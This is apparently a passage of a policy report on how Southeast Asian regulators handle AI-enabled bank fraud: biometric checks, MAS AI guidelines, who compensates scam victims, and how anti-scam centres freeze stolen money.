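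MAS's Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management cover the banks' own systems. MAS consulted on them from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), the four main expectations are that institutions should make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks from a system's development to its retirement, manage the risks of AI supplied by others, and match their effort to the level of risk.

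Tan (2026) explains in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that the board and senior management must decide how much AI risk the institution will accept and set policies to match. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts of the MAS guidelines on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027. The parts on controls over an AI system's life cycle, and on the skills and resources an institution needs, apply from 7 October 2028.

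MAS guidelines are not law, and MAS does not penalise a bank simply for departing from them. But it considers how well a bank follows them when it assesses the bank's overall risk, which gives banks a reason to follow them. A consortium of 24 firms worked with MAS on a handbook with case studies, which came out on 20 March 2026, and four days later the Association of Banks in Singapore published its own handbook on generative AI, according to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*.

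A bank's defences against deepfakes may themselves fall under the guidelines, because face matching and most liveness tests use AI. Many banks buy these tools, and CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that a bank is responsible for AI in its services even when another company develops or operates it. If a tool repeatedly rejected customers with darker skin, for example, the bank could hardly blame the supplier. MAS will expect a bank that has a deepfake detector to know how often it fails, though it does not order any bank to buy one.

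AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, complicate the identity check further. If a customer's agent asks a bank to make a payment, there is no face to scan. In November, Tan (2026) reported in *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* that MAS plans a protocol to help institutions establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate. MAS will also ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents. FATF has imagined criminals using agents to run hundreds of mule accounts, so banks will need to recognise honest customers' agents and stop those run by launderers.

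### Vietnam's compulsory face match

Vietnam's central bank, the State Bank of Vietnam (SBV), has required banks to use a biometric check for larger online transfers since 1 July 2024, under Decision 2345 of 18 December 2023. Deposit Insurance of Vietnam's *Enhancing Confidentiality and Security for Digital Bank Customers* (2024) gives the threshold as any single transfer above 10 million dong (about US$380), or payments totalling more than 20 million dong in a day. The daily threshold makes it harder to avoid the check by splitting a large sum into smaller transfers.

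The choice of reference data is the strongest part of the design. According to DTiNews' *Banks to stop accepting passports for Vietnamese customers from 2026*, a customer's biometric data must match the data in their chip-based identity card or high-level electronic identity account. A fraudster who edits the photo on a stolen card, as in Indonesia, would fail this check because the chip holds the original. A good deepfake of the real cardholder could still match, so the rule also depends on banks' liveness tests.

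Biometric enrolment took time. SBV's payments director, Pham Anh Tuan, said about 38 million accounts had been enrolled by late September 2024, according to Doanh nghiệp Hội nhập's *Significant drop in fraud cases following nearly three months of biometric authentication* (2024). VnEconomy reported that 57 banks and 39 payment intermediaries had built in biometric checks by October 2025. The Vietnam News Agency reported nearly 155 million verified customer records in April 2026.

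SBV reports a large drop in fraud. In the first month, the number of accounts receiving fraud money was about 72% below the seven-month average, according to Viet Nam News' *Fraudulent accounts drop by 72 per cent after biometric authentication campaign*. VietnamPlus' *Nationwide banking data "cleanup" boosts digital payment security* later reported a 52% fall in accounts receiving illicit funds and a 59% fall in fraud and theft cases involving individuals, compared with the period before July 2024. The smaller fall might mean that criminals adapted, but the two comparisons use different baselines.

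The rule probably works against authorised transfer fraud when the gang tries to move the money out of a mule account, because someone who has bought a stranger's password can no longer send on a large sum without the stranger's face. It is less likely to stop the first transfer, since a deceived victim will willingly scan their own face. Pham credited the rule with deterring criminals from using personal accounts to transfer money, which fits this explanation. However, banks supplied the underlying data, and the figures cannot separate the effect of the face match from that of other measures that began in the same period. One of these, a shared warning system, had halted more than 1.2 million transactions by March 2026, according to Index.vn's *Biometric authentication and the SIMO system*.

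Criminals could also switch to company accounts, and the State Bank of Vietnam's later changes suggest that some did. Its press release on Circular 77/2025 mentioned criminals' use of "ghost" companies, deepfakes and malware. Since the circular took effect on 1 March 2026, new corporate customers have needed a biometric match or a secure electronic signature for transfers above 50 million dong, or 100 million dong in a day. Banking apps must shut down when they detect signs of tampering, to counter injection attacks. *Mobile banking must meet new security standards from March 1, 2026* (Thanh Vinh, 2026) reports that banks must also reassess their apps' security every three months. LuatVietnam's *Circular No. 77/2025/TT-NHNN "tightens" online banking security from March 1, 2026* notes that the rules now cover Mobile Money, which lets people pay through their phone account.

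SBV has also tightened the rules for issuing cards and accounts. Since 5 January 2026, card issuers must meet new customers in person and match their biometric data to their identity documents, according to VOV's *Vietnam adopts mandatory biometric authentication for new bank cards*. In August, SBV planned to close accounts that had been inactive for at least three years. Criminals had exploited some old accounts, and people had opened others with falsified papers, according to Vietstock's *SBV moves to close dormant bank accounts to curb financial fraud* (2026).

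### Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines

The other central banks and financial authorities have focused more on how customers approve payments. A one-time password is a short code, often sent by text message, that a customer enters to confirm a login or payment. Malware such as GoldPickaxe can intercept the code, and a victim can read it out to a caller who claims to be from the bank. Several regulators therefore want banks to replace these codes with approval inside an app tied to one phone. The table shows the position at the end of 2025.

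| Country | Remote identity checks | Approving payments | Bank's own AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Binding e-KYC policy from 2020, revised in 2024 | Central bank told banks in 2022 to move away from text-message codes | Discussion paper, August 2025 |
| Thailand | Binding rules on customer identification | Face scan for mobile transfers of 50,000 baht, or 200,000 baht in a day, since 2023; one phone per user | Draft guidelines, June 2025 |
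| Indonesia | Binding rules allow remote checks | Binding rules require two authentication factors | Guidance for banks, April 2025 |
| Philippines | Binding e-KYC rules from 2023 | Banks must limit codes sent by text or email, with a deadline of June 2026 | General technology-risk rules |

In all four countries, the rules on identity and payments are binding on banks, but most of what regulators have written about banks' AI is advice or a draft. A supervisor can check whether a bank still sends codes by text message, but it is harder to write an enforceable rule on managing a language model responsibly, and the regulators are still learning how banks use the technology.

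Thailand's face scan requirement is similar to Vietnam's but starts at about US$1,500, compared with US$380 in Vietnam. Vietnam's rule therefore covers many more ordinary payments but also interrupts more honest customers. In Indonesia, where the loan fraud occurred, OJK has so far spoken about deepfakes mostly in general terms. At an industry event reported in VOI's *Deepfake Threats Getting More Sophisticated*, it said that supervision must evolve along with the technology. Lenders cannot tell from that statement which liveness tests are good enough.

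### Does a compulsory face scan create new problems?

Critics of compulsory biometrics argue that they make faces worth stealing, and that customers cannot change their faces as they would a password. There is some evidence for this in Thailand. Its face-scan policy came out in March 2023, banks had to apply it by July, and Group-IB found the earliest traces of the GoldPickaxe malware in early October. The company concluded that the criminals had needed only three months to develop a way of collecting faces. A Thai app that asks for a face scan and an identity card is clearly a response to banks that check both, although the timing does not prove that the policy prompted the malware.

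Regulators have responded mainly with technical measures. MAS recommends encryption and cancellable biometrics, which limit the damage when criminals steal a bank's stored face data. These measures don't protect a victim who records their own face in a malicious app. To guard against this, a bank needs the phone checks and live capture that Vietnam tightened in 2026. Faces are also hard to keep secret, since Group-IB notes that face-swapping tools can work from a single photo and most people have photos online. A face scan can therefore add security only if the bank can tell that the face is live and on a phone it has reason to trust. Data protection authorities are responsible for the legal requirements on banks that store faces.

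The other objection is that some customers cannot comply. They may have an old phone or an identity card without a chip, live far from a branch, or have a face that the software often misreads. In the week the rule began, SBV's deputy governor, Pham Tien Dzung, said that transactions had gone smoothly and that the banking industry's key goal was to protect customers' legitimate rights and interests, according to the State Bank of Vietnam's *Adding one more protective shield to better protect customers using banking services* (2024). The threshold also partly addressed the objection, since anyone could still make small transfers without a scan.

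VietNamNet reported that from 1 January 2026 banks in Vietnam would suspend all online transactions for customers who had not completed biometric verification, including companies whose legal representatives had not enrolled. Banks told customers to visit the nearest branch. From the same day, Vietnamese citizens could no longer use a passport as identification at a bank, for withdrawals or payments, according to Viet Nam News' *Banks stop accepting transactions by passport for VN customers from 2026*. A citizen living abroad with only a valid passport might therefore find it hard to restore online access.

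Vietnam has shown that a state can put more than 100 million records through a biometric check within two years, but SBV has not published how many people lost access. Its claim of 100% coverage applies to active digital payment accounts, so it leaves out anyone who stopped using theirs because they could not enrol. FATF tells institutions to protect and expand access to finance while they strengthen their checks, but it does not explain how to weigh one against the other.

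## Who bears the loss when a customer is deceived?

Customers in Southeast Asia usually bear the loss when they send money to a fraudster themselves. They are more likely to be repaid when a criminal got into the account and made the payment, particularly if the bank had neglected a security duty. Since 2024, regulators in several countries have put these duties in writing, and who gets money back depends on small differences in the wording.

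### Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework

In December 2021, fraudsters sent texts that appeared to come from the bank OCBC and emptied the accounts of people who entered their passwords on fake websites. Nearly 800 customers lost S$13.7 million. OCBC repaid them all as a gesture of goodwill, which set no rule for later victims. MAS and IMDA proposed a Shared Responsibility Framework in October 2023 (IMDA, *Public consultation on Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams*, 2023) and published the final guidelines a year later. The framework took effect on 16 December 2024.

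Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF) covers one kind of phishing. IMDA's diagram *Understanding the Proposed Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)* and MariBank's customer summary *Shared Responsibility Framework* set out the conditions. The scammer must impersonate a legitimate organisation that serves people in Singapore and reach the customer through a digital channel such as text message, email or WhatsApp. The customer must enter their account credentials on a fake website or app, and the scammer must then use them to take over the account and make unauthorised transactions. The account must belong to one or more individuals, and card accounts are excluded.

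According to Mondaq's *Combatting Payment Account Fraud*, the framework excludes victims who gave their credentials directly to the scammer by text, by phone or in person, victims of malware, and anyone who meant to make the payment at the time. Many of the frauds where AI is most useful fall under these exclusions. The framework doesn't apply if a cloned voice persuades someone to read out a banking password over the phone, or if a malicious app like GoldPickaxe records a victim's face. But a victim may be covered if a language model writes a convincing email that leads them to a fake banking site.

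Banks and payment firms that issue these accounts have five duties:

- They must impose a 12-hour cooling-off period when someone activates a digital security token (the part of a banking app that approves payments) or logs in on a new device. During those hours, nobody can carry out high-risk activities, such as adding a payee or changing contact details.
- They must alert the customer immediately to such an activation and to high-risk activities.
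- They must send immediate alerts about outgoing payments.
- They must run a reporting channel at all hours and offer a "kill switch" that lets customers block their own accounts.
- They must watch for accounts that someone is rapidly draining.

MAS and IMDA added the fifth duty after the consultation (Goh and Tok, *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams*). Banks had six more months to prepare for it, according to *Singapore*, a summary of the duties by the law firm Baker McKenzie. An account counts as rapidly drained if it held at least S$50,000 and more than half the balance leaves within a day (Tham, 2024). The bank must then block the suspicious payments or hold them for 24 hours.

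Telecom firms have three duties, all about text messages. They may accept texts that display a sender's name only from authorised aggregators, which deliver bulk texts for businesses. They must block such texts from anyone else and filter all texts for known phishing links.

MAS and IMDA assign liability in a fixed order, which they call a waterfall. The bank comes first because it holds the customer's money, and they expect it to pay if it breached any of its duties. If the bank met its duties but the telecom firm did not, the telecom firm must pay. If both met their duties, the customer gets nothing under the framework. The bank and the telecom firm each first assess their own compliance, which gives them an advantage in any dispute. A customer who disagrees with the bank can, however, go to the Financial Industry Disputes Resolution Centre.

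### A fake text from the bank

Suppose a customer with S$80,000 in a savings account gets a text about a suspicious login that appears to be from her bank. She follows the link and types her username, password and one-time password into a copy of the bank's website. The scammer uses them to activate a digital token on his own phone, and later transfers money out. This case meets all four conditions.

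If the bank let the scammer add a payee two hours after he activated the token, it breached the cooling-off duty and should pay. It should also pay if it failed to alert the customer to the activation or the transfers, or if nobody answered when she called to report the fraud. If the bank did everything properly, a telecom firm that had accepted the scam text from an unauthorised aggregator, or had no filter for known phishing links, would have to pay. If the same message came by WhatsApp, the case would still qualify, but no telecom duty would apply.

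She could also receive no compensation. The scammer might wait 12 hours and then send S$40,000 while she slept through every alert. Because that is exactly half her balance, the duty to stop rapid draining would not apply. A customer with S$45,000 could lose all of it without triggering that duty.

Payments by telecom firms will probably be rare. When the regulators announced the framework, Singapore's four mobile network operators said they had already implemented their duties, according to MARKETECH APAC's *Singapore's major mobile network operators assures public of compliance*. A scam text with a new link that no filter recognises can get through without any telecom firm breaking a rule.

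### The S$4.9 million Zoom transfer

The Zoom fraud with the fake prime minister meets the framework's first conditions, since the scammers impersonated real institutions and reached the victim on WhatsApp. It fails the others because the police accounts mention no fake banking site or stolen password, and the victim made the transfers himself, believing he was lending money to his government. Mondaq lists investment scams and love scams as examples of excluded payments, and a loan to a fake government is hard to distinguish from a fake investment.

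The banks' duties were also poorly suited to this fraud. An alert would only have told the victim about a transfer he had made himself. The telecom duties cover text messages, but the scammers used WhatsApp, email and Zoom. If the money came from a company's account, that alone would rule out a claim.

He could still ask his bank for help. Banks have their own "discretionary goodwill frameworks" for scam victims, according to the regulators' October 2024 announcement, which Mondo Visione republished. But a bank can refuse to pay, and a payment of this size seems unlikely. His best hope is probably that police recover some of the money.

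In October 2024, before the framework began, the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked about compensation for scams other than phishing, such as those using malware, according to the Leader of the Opposition's *Update on Implementation of Shared Responsibility Framework for Phishing Scams* (2024). Gan Kim Yong, answering for the prime minister, pointed to a large fall in malware scams. His answer is reasonable for malware, but it does not help people whom scammers deceive into paying.

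### The man who ignored his bank's alerts

Victims of unauthorised transactions outside the framework have other protection. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Shared Responsibility Framework for FIs, Telcos, and consumers for phishing scams* (2024) explains that MAS's E-Payments User Protection Guidelines set a baseline for losses from unauthorised and mistaken payments. The guidelines also cover credit cards, and the bank CIMB (2025) tells its customers that they have duties under them. Card agreements also limit customers' losses, and a tribunal ruling in June 2026 concerned one such agreement.

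The case reported in *Phishing scam victim's bank claim dismissed* (Toh, 2026) began when a man tried to buy something he had seen advertised on TikTok. He typed his card details into a site that may have been fake. Late on 4 June 2024, his bank texted him a one-time password for adding the card to Apple Pay and told him to contact the bank if he had not made the request. A second text confirmed that the card had been added, and the bank sent further alerts on 6 and 12 June. He ignored them all because he did not use Apple Pay and assumed they did not concern him.

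Between 17 and 23 June, scammers used the customer's card to make 22 payments, worth S$3,811.72, to top up Japanese electronic wallets. He received no alerts because each payment was below S$200 and the bank by default sent alerts only for purchases above S$500. The bank noticed the pattern on 23 June, tried to call him and blocked the card. It later recovered S$355.34 and declined to cover the remaining S$3,456.38. The dispute resolution centre did not find in his favour, so he went to the Small Claims Tribunals.

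The Shared Responsibility Framework could not help him. It excludes card accounts, and Fintech News Singapore reported that it covers only scams that arise after it took effect. Under the card agreement, a customer was generally liable for up to S$100 of unauthorised transactions made before he notified the bank. He had to bear the full amount if he acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, or if he delayed unreasonably in reporting that his card was lost or stolen.

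In the bank's view, the man had shown gross negligence by giving away his card details and password and by ignoring the warnings. The magistrate, Joel Tan, found that he had probably given them away in a phishing scam, but said this did not automatically amount to gross negligence, because such scams can deceive reasonably cautious people. His failure to act decided the case. The first text should have "sounded the loudest of alarm bells", and he had nearly two weeks after it to call the bank before the scammers spent anything. CNA's *Man lost S$3,800 in card phishing scam after clicking on TikTok ad* (2026) quotes the tribunal as calling his conduct a "sustained course of omissions".

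Other courts do not have to follow the ruling, but both sides can use its reasoning. A customer can argue that being fooled once is not gross negligence. A bank can argue that a customer who ignored its alerts should bear the loss. Under the Shared Responsibility Framework, banks must send many such alerts, so each one helps a bank meet its duty and may later count against the customer. That would be fairer if alerts were rare and easy to understand, but many people will not realise at 11pm that a message about a payment service they have never used means that someone has their card.

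### Malaysia's rules for banks and e-wallets

Malaysia also distinguishes between payments made by a thief and payments made by a deceived customer. In October 2024 the central bank, Bank Negara Malaysia, issued a policy document on fair treatment for victims of unauthorised e-banking transactions. It does not cover transfers the customer authorised, although The Star's *Central bank eyes stronger safeguards for bank fraud victims* (2026) reports that these make up about 95% of the country's online fraud cases.

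For unauthorised transactions, the policy is broader than Singapore's framework because it covers malware and doesn't require a fake website. RinggitPlus' *BNM*, an article on a personal finance site, explains that a bank must look for weaknesses in its own authentication, alerts and response before it examines what the customer did. Bernama's *Telcos, Digital Platforms May Be Included in Fraud Compensation in the Future* (2026) lists the possible outcomes. The bank pays in full if gaps in its security controls were the only cause. It pays part if the customer shares the fault and the bank did not act quickly to prevent further losses after the first fraud attempt. It pays nothing if it acted as required and the customer was solely at fault, for instance by installing a harmful app despite warnings, or if the customer refuses to cooperate with the investigation.

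Deciding partial compensation takes more judgement than applying Singapore's list of duties. In The Star's *Banks must be accountable for scam losses caused by their security flaws* (2025), Malaysia's deputy finance minister, Lim Hui Ying, gave the example of a bank that fails to block repeated transactions within a short time. A victim cannot easily predict how much the bank will offer. The central bank says it expects decisions to become more consistent as the policy matures.

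E-wallet providers face a stricter rule. On 1 July 2026, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that they must compensate scam victims in full within seven working days if they fail to implement the central bank's preventive measures, even if the user's negligence contributed to the loss. The Star's *Consumers get greater protection from scams* (2026) reports the measures that he listed for banks and eligible e-wallet providers:

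- stronger authentication of transactions
- a cooling-off period for high-risk transactions
- restricting each account to one registered device
- a dedicated fraud hotline
- a kill switch

An e-wallet user who carelessly gave away a password could therefore recover the full loss if the provider had no cooling-off period, while an equally careless bank customer might recover only part of it.

Anwar spoke of scam victims in general, but most of the measures he listed protect against someone else taking over an account. They would probably do little for a user who paid a fake shop from their own phone. In The Star's *Call for clear e-wallet scam rules* (2026), consumer groups asked for a standard definition of negligence by e-wallet providers. Many disputes will be over whether a provider that had a fraud hotline, but answered it slowly, had implemented the measure.

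Customers who disagree with a bank's offer can go to the Financial Markets Ombudsman Service, but the central bank acknowledged in its 2025 annual report that many do not know this. Malay Mail (2025) reported that the central bank also requires financial firms to acknowledge a complaint by the next day and to decide simple cases within five working days and others within 20.

### Thailand, Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam

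The other countries rely on broader rules about fault. The table shows the position at the end of 2025.

| Country | Main rule | Who may have to pay | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Emergency decree on technology crime, amended in April 2025 | Banks, payment firms, telecom firms and social media platforms | Whether the firm can prove it met its regulator's standards |
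| Indonesia | OJK's consumer protection regulation of 2023 | Banks and other financial firms | Whether the firm or the customer was at fault |
| Philippines | Anti-Financial Account Scamming Act of 2024 | Banks, e-wallet providers and other supervised institutions | Whether the institution had adequate controls and took enough care |
| Vietnam | Central bank rules on payment accounts and cards | Banks and other payment providers | Whether the customer was at fault, and the terms of the account |

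Thailand's decree has the widest reach. It makes the listed firms share responsibility for losses from technology crime unless they can prove that they followed their regulators' standards for preventing it. This reverses the usual burden of proof, which helps victims because they cannot see a bank's fraud controls. The decree counts online fraud in general as technology crime, so it does not automatically exclude victims who sent the money themselves. A Thai victim of a fake Zoom meeting could at least ask whether the bank and the messaging service had met their standards.

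Several regulators set the standards, including the Bank of Thailand for banks and the National Broadcasting and Telecommunications Commission for phone companies. A firm that meets a weak standard can escape liability even if it could easily have done more. The decree also sets no percentages for dividing a loss among firms. If a firm refuses to pay, the victim has to go to court, so payouts will depend on individual judgments. Thailand's broad claim may therefore be slow to enforce, whereas a bank in Singapore can assess the narrower claim available there from its own records.

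In Indonesia, a financial firm must compensate customers for losses caused by errors, negligence or unlawful conduct by the firm or people working for it. It can avoid liability by showing that the customer was at fault. A customer who gave a one-time password to a caller posing as bank staff will find it hard to recover the money, because the bank can point to its warnings never to share the code. Customers can take disputes to the financial sector's alternative dispute resolution body or to court. In the loan fraud that Group-IB investigated, the person whose identity the criminals used would have a stronger case, because they had no part in the application and the lender's own check failed.

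The Philippine law requires an institution to return lost funds if it lacked adequate risk controls or did not exercise the highest degree of diligence. That test is demanding on paper, but the law's offence of social engineering covers people who trick others out of account information to get into their accounts. It is less clear where this leaves customers who made the transfer themselves. Filipinos also have a cheaper option than going to court, because a 2022 consumer protection law lets the central bank rule on claims of up to 10 million pesos against the institutions it supervises.

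Vietnam's central bank requires payment providers to compensate customers for losses that were not the customer's fault, subject to the account agreement and other law. The compulsory face match for larger transfers may affect these disputes, because a passed check gives the bank a record suggesting that the customer approved the transfer. A customer who says the face was a deepfake would then need the bank to examine its own liveness test, because an ordinary customer cannot examine it.

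### Do payouts make firms careful or customers careless?

The case for making firms pay is that they can prevent fraud more cheaply than their customers can. Suppose a fraud detection system would cost a bank S$1 million a year and prevent S$5 million in customers' losses. A bank that bears none of those losses has little financial reason to buy it, apart from its reputation. If the bank bore a quarter of them, the system would save it S$1.25 million, which is more than the system costs. Customers cannot buy the system themselves. The same reasoning applies to telecom firms and platforms, which can block a message or advertisement before anyone sees it.

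The objection is that customers also affect the risk, and may stop checking who they are paying if they expect a refund. RinggitPlus describes both effects, and Bank Negara Malaysia has said that extending its policy could "unintentionally compromise customer vigilance". Singapore's regulators called vigilance the "first line of defense against scams" in the diagram explaining their proposal. Refunds for authorised transfers could also attract false claims, because a customer could send money to an accomplice and report a scam. Such claims are harder to make about unauthorised transactions, since the bank can check which device and location the payment came from.

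A firm that has met every duty listed in Singapore's framework owes nothing, so the framework gives it no financial reason to do more, however many customers lose money. A rule requiring banks to refund victims regardless of fault would give banks a reason to keep improving, but would also remove most of the customer's financial risk. Britain has gone much further than any Southeast Asian country by requiring banks to refund many victims of authorised transfer fraud. Hong Kong's banking regulator began consulting banks in September 2025 on guidance for handling such claims, according to the HKMA's *Who Bears the Responsibility for Scam Losses?* (2025).

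There is some evidence that duties of this kind change how banks behave. In October 2025, after the duty to watch for drained accounts had come into force, Singapore's seven largest retail banks announced a safeguard for personal accounts holding at least S$50,000, the same balance as in the framework. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Banks launch enhanced safeguards to better protect accounts from scammers* explains that banks will hold or reject large withdrawals from these accounts. Honest customers bear part of the burden, because legitimate payments may also be delayed and customers are advised to plan share purchases and other urgent transactions in advance. But the hold may also protect people who have been deceived into paying, whom the framework would never compensate, by giving them time to reconsider.

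Malaysia's evidence is harder to interpret. The central bank says that about 26% more victims received full or partial compensation in 2025 than in the previous year, and presents this as a sign that its policy has made banks more accountable. But the increase could partly reflect more fraud or more complaints, and the figure does not measure what share of victims were compensated or how much they received. Some banks also reported no malware cases in 2025, after strengthening their defences.

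Compensation may have encouraged those improvements, but it was not the only cause. New Straits Times (2024) reported that the central bank's 2022 security measures, including the move away from text-message codes, had already reduced unauthorised online banking fraud before the compensation policy could have had much effect. Singapore's malware scams had also fallen sharply by October 2024, without a scheme to compensate victims. Better security can evidently reduce this kind of fraud whoever bears the loss.

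The evidence that refunds make customers careless is weaker still. Bank Negara Malaysia raised carelessness as a risk of extending its policy, not as something it had seen. The man in Singapore's tribunal case was careless, but he ignored the alerts because he thought they were irrelevant, and there is no sign that he was counting on a refund. Deceived customers generally don't know they are taking a risk, which limits how much the prospect of a refund can influence them. That prospect might matter more when the bank has given a clear warning and the customer has to decide whether to go ahead.

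False claims could become a problem under Malaysia's e-wallet rule, because seven working days leaves little time to investigate. A provider that has implemented all the measures can refuse to pay, but one that has missed a measure may have to refund some dishonest users along with the honest ones. That gives providers a strong reason to implement them all.

Bank Negara Malaysia sees merit in making telecom firms and digital platforms contribute to compensation, and it is assessing whether to extend its policy to help vulnerable customers. Limiting the extension to this group could reduce the risk that customers become careless, since these people are less able to protect themselves. But the bank would have to define who is vulnerable, and a well-educated businessman deceived by a convincing deepfake of a prime minister on Zoom would probably not qualify.

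## How is stolen money stopped?

Victims of authorised transfer fraud can rarely make their bank repay them, so most recover their money only if someone freezes it before the fraudsters withdraw it. Over the past few years, police, banks and regulators in the region have tried to freeze money faster, using joint offices, new legal powers and software that traces it between banks.

### From the victim's account to cash or cryptocurrency

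If a victim sends S$30,000 to a mule account at noon, whoever controls that account could split the money between accounts at three other banks by 12:05. By 12:30, one mule might have withdrawn S$10,000 in cash, another bought cryptocurrency and a third sent his share abroad. Investigators call this layering, and instant payment systems make it easy because they move money between banks in seconds at any hour.

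Each transfer takes the gang almost no effort, but tracing it takes a good deal of time. The victim's bank can see which account received the S$30,000, but not what happened next. It has to ask the second bank, which has to ask three more. If each bank takes an hour to answer and the gang moves the money every ten minutes, the people tracing it fall further behind at every step.

OJK, Indonesia's financial services authority, says scammers are harder to trace when they use merchants, digital payment systems and virtual assets as well as mule accounts. A payment to a merchant looks like an ordinary purchase. Still, much of the money starts out where a licensed firm can see it. In an interview with CybersecAsia, a manager at the fraud-prevention company SEON said that scammers in Southeast Asia most often receive money by bank transfer (48%) or e-wallet (36%).

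Stolen money often leaves the banking system as cryptocurrency. The Singapore Police Force put cryptocurrency losses at S$65.5 million in the first half of 2026, or 16% of all scam losses. That figure covers only cryptocurrency that victims sent from their own accounts or wallets. It excludes bank transfers that mules later convert to cryptocurrency, so the share of losses that ends up as cryptocurrency must be higher. Police also report victims handing over cash, gold and luxury watches in person, which banks cannot freeze.

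Victims usually report too late. Stolen money scatters within half an hour to an hour, but 80% of victims report 12 hours after the fraud, according to Hudiyanto, an official of the Indonesian task force against illegal finance, cited in Safina (2026), *IASC Terima 741.545 Laporan Scam, 80% Korban Lapor Setelah 12 Jam*. People who find an unknown payment on their account may call the bank at once, but those who believe they have made an investment or lent money to their government have no reason to call anyone until they discover the fraud.

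### How a report moves through an anti-scam centre

Anti-scam centres help police trace stolen money faster by putting the people who have the necessary information in one place or on one system. In Singapore, bank staff have worked alongside police at the Anti-Scam Centre since 2019. An officer who receives a report can ask the bank that received the money to freeze what is left and say where the rest went, then ask the next bank to do the same. In March 2025 the centre added a team that traces cryptocurrency.

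Indonesia's centre, which OJK leads, opened on 22 November 2024. Victims can enter a case into the centre's system themselves or report it to their bank or payment firm, which enters it for them. By 28 October 2026, victims had entered slightly more than half of the reports themselves (390,556 of 737,686), according to Saputra (2026), in *IASC Terima 737.686 Laporan Kasus Penipuan hingga Oktober 2026*. Once a case is reported, banks, payment firms and phone companies act on the accounts and numbers in the report. Hudiyanto said a report is useful even when the money has gone, because the centre can block accounts, numbers and links before the gang uses them on someone else.

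Indonesian victims must also file a police complaint to get back any money that remains. In January 2026, OJK and the national police agreed that victims could do this through the centre's own system, according to OJK (2026).

Malaysians can report a scam to their bank or to the National Scam Response Centre, which opened in October 2022, on its hotline, 997. At first, staff had to trace a payment by contacting one bank after another. In August 2024 the central bank and the payments operator PayNet launched the National Fraud Portal, which automates much of this tracing across banks so that each bank knows what to hold. Police investigate the case and can order a longer freeze.

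Thailand's centre opened in November 2023 and runs the 1441 hotline. It follows a procedure set by the 2023 emergency decree on technology crime. A bank that receives a victim's report must suspend the transaction and alert the other banks along the money's route. The victim then has 72 hours to complain to the police, who have seven days from the complaint to decide whether the money should stay frozen. These deadlines protect account holders from an indefinite freeze based only on a phone call, but a victim who delays the police complaint can lose the hold on the money.

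### What "recovered" means

Officials use similar words for different results. In Singapore, "recovered" money is money that police have frozen in the accounts or wallets of scammers and mules. Police explain in a footnote to their half-year report that the term does not mean money returned to victims. Indonesia publishes separate figures for money blocked and money returned.

| | Indonesia | Singapore |
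|---|---|---|
| Period | 22 November 2024 to 28 October 2026 | January to June 2026 |
| Reports | 737,686 | 16,821 |
| Money frozen | Rp967.5 billion (about US$53 million) | S$97.7 million |
| Money returned to victims | Rp208.9 billion (about US$12 million) | Not part of the "recovered" figure |

The money frozen in Singapore equals about 24% of the S$410.6 million that victims reported losing in the same six months. The nearest comparable figures for Indonesia are older. By 17 August 2025, according to OJK, the centre had blocked Rp349.3 billion of the Rp4.6 trillion that victims had reported losing, or about 8%. Singapore's share may be higher partly because its police and banks have worked in one office for years. It has also had far fewer reports to handle, about 90 a day compared with more than 1,000 a day in Indonesia between August and October 2026.

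Indonesia is blocking a much larger share of the accounts that victims report. It had blocked 20% of them by August 2025 and just over half (743,589 of 1,471,112) by late October 2026.

The centre has been slower to return money than to block it. By June 2026 it had blocked Rp674 billion and returned almost Rp200 billion. Four months later it had blocked nearly Rp300 billion more, but the amount returned had risen by only about Rp10 billion. Hudiyanto blamed low returns on late reporting, which explains why there is little left to block but not why money already blocked has not been returned. One likely obstacle is the need for a police complaint. Another is that a mule account often holds several victims' money, and the bank has to work out whose it is.

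Few Indonesian scam victims had got any money back by the start of 2026. OJK's *Indonesia Anti-Scam Centre Berhasil Kembalikan Rp161 Miliar Dana Masyarakat Korban Scam* (2026) reports that Rp161 billion was returned to 1,070 people, an average of about Rp150 million (more than US$8,000) each. The Indonesia Anti-Scam Centre had received over 225,000 reports by August 2025, so fewer than one report in 200 had led to a refund.

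Singapore also counts the losses it prevents, which came to at least S$127.1 million in the first half of 2026. Police and banks prevented much of this by texting warnings to customers who seemed to be in the middle of a scam, without waiting for a report. Three such operations sent more than 11,700 messages to over 9,180 people and, by the police's estimate, averted S$99.5 million in losses. In September, CNA's *Over S$46 million in potential scam losses averted in joint operation* (2026) reported another operation, which sent 3,300 messages to 2,700 customers.

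These estimates depend on how much more the victims would have sent, which nobody can observe. The S$99.5 million works out at about S$10,800 a person, well below the average loss per scam case of about S$24,400 but eight times the median. The estimate is therefore plausible only if the messages reached people who were more deeply involved than a typical victim. The approach does address late reporting, because it reaches people who do not yet know they are being scammed.

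### Who can hold the money, and for how long?

A bank that freezes a customer's money without legal authority may break its contract, and it may break confidentiality rules if it tells another bank why. Several countries have therefore written the power to hold money into law.

| Power | Who uses it | What triggers it | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines: hold on disputed funds (2024 law) | Banks, e-wallet providers and other supervised institutions | A suspicious transfer or a complaint | 30 days, unless a court extends it |
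| Thailand: suspension of a transaction (2023 decree) | Banks, then police | A victim's report or the bank's own suspicion | 7 days from the police complaint, unless the authorities order a longer freeze |
| Singapore: restriction order on a victim (2025 law) | Police | Reason to believe the person will pay a scammer | 180 days |
| Singapore: account disabling order (2026 bill) | Police | Suspicion that someone has used or will use the account for a scam | 60 days |
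| Singapore: service limitation order (2026 bill) | Police | Suspicion that a person will use a service for a scam | 3 years |

The Philippines' Anti-Financial Account Scamming Act is unusual in letting financial firms make the first decision on whether to hold money. A bank that receives a suspicious transfer can hold the money while it and the sending bank check the facts, and bank secrecy law does not prevent them from sharing the information they need. Institutions that follow the rules are not liable for holding money, but those that fail to hold it when they should can be liable for the loss.

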